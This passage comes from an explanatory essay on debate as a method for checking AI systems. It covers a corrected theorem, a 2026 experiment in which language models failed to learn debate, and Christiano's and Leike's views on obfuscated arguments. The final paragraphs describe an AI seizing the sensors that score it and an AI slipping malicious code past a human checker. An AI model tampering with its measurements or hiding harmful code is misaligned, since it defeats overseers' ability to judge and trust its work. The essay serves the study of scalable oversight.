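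The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of fragility. Three researchers who then joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the revised version appeared in July 2026. The original and corrected definitions differ only in which probabilities they allow to change. The mistake shows that experts can miss a false step even in an argument only a few pages long.

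In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play this game. Their prover and estimator argued about multiple-choice questions on long passages of text, while a stronger model judged the final claims. Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent, and the prover barely changed its behaviour. In one debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the original question, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability of about 50 per cent, even though it could read the passage.

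Guan and Hou argue that an incentive to be honest is of little use if training can't find the honest strategy, which is a fair point about any result of this kind. But they used small models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments directly. They say their results don't refute the method, and the experiment is even weaker evidence about whether the much stronger models of 2026 could learn it.

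### How far checking can go

In a 2023 discussion of OpenAI's plans for aligning more capable systems, Christiano wrote that debate and iterated amplification were unlikely to "scale up indefinitely without major conceptual progress". He considered obfuscated arguments a big part of the obstacle, but saw little sign that they were a practical problem yet for aligning "modestly superhuman" systems. He thought the difficulties in research on debate and on splitting up tasks had mostly been more boring ones.

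Jan Leike, who was leading that work at OpenAI, was less worried. He thought there had never been good reason to believe such methods would scale indefinitely. The work he cared about most was getting AI to help with alignment research, and he didn't expect obfuscated arguments to be a serious obstacle there for some time. He thought the important question was whether a smart AI could slip something harmful, such as malicious code, past a motivated person with an equally smart AI helping to look for it.

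These views are compatible. A person with a good AI assistant may be able to check the work of a system somewhat better than the best experts, particularly if its arguments are short or robust. Christiano doubts that this can continue without limit, and a defender who relies on strategies no human can conceive needs checking to work far beyond the point where Christiano was confident in it.

If people can't judge a plan in advance, they could try it and see what happens. Christiano was wary of this because an AI that learns from results may discover that it gets the highest score by seizing control of the sensors that measure them. If overseers instead judge only the plan, the AI can't benefit from consequences they don't know about, but it will lose to a rival that can. In 2023, he thought neither problem was serious yet and AI systems might do a lot of useful research before sensor tampering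 became dangerous. He expected it eventually would. Developers would then need a breakthrough, a way to judge plans in advance that didn't leave their AI behind its rivals, or good luck in how their models generalise.
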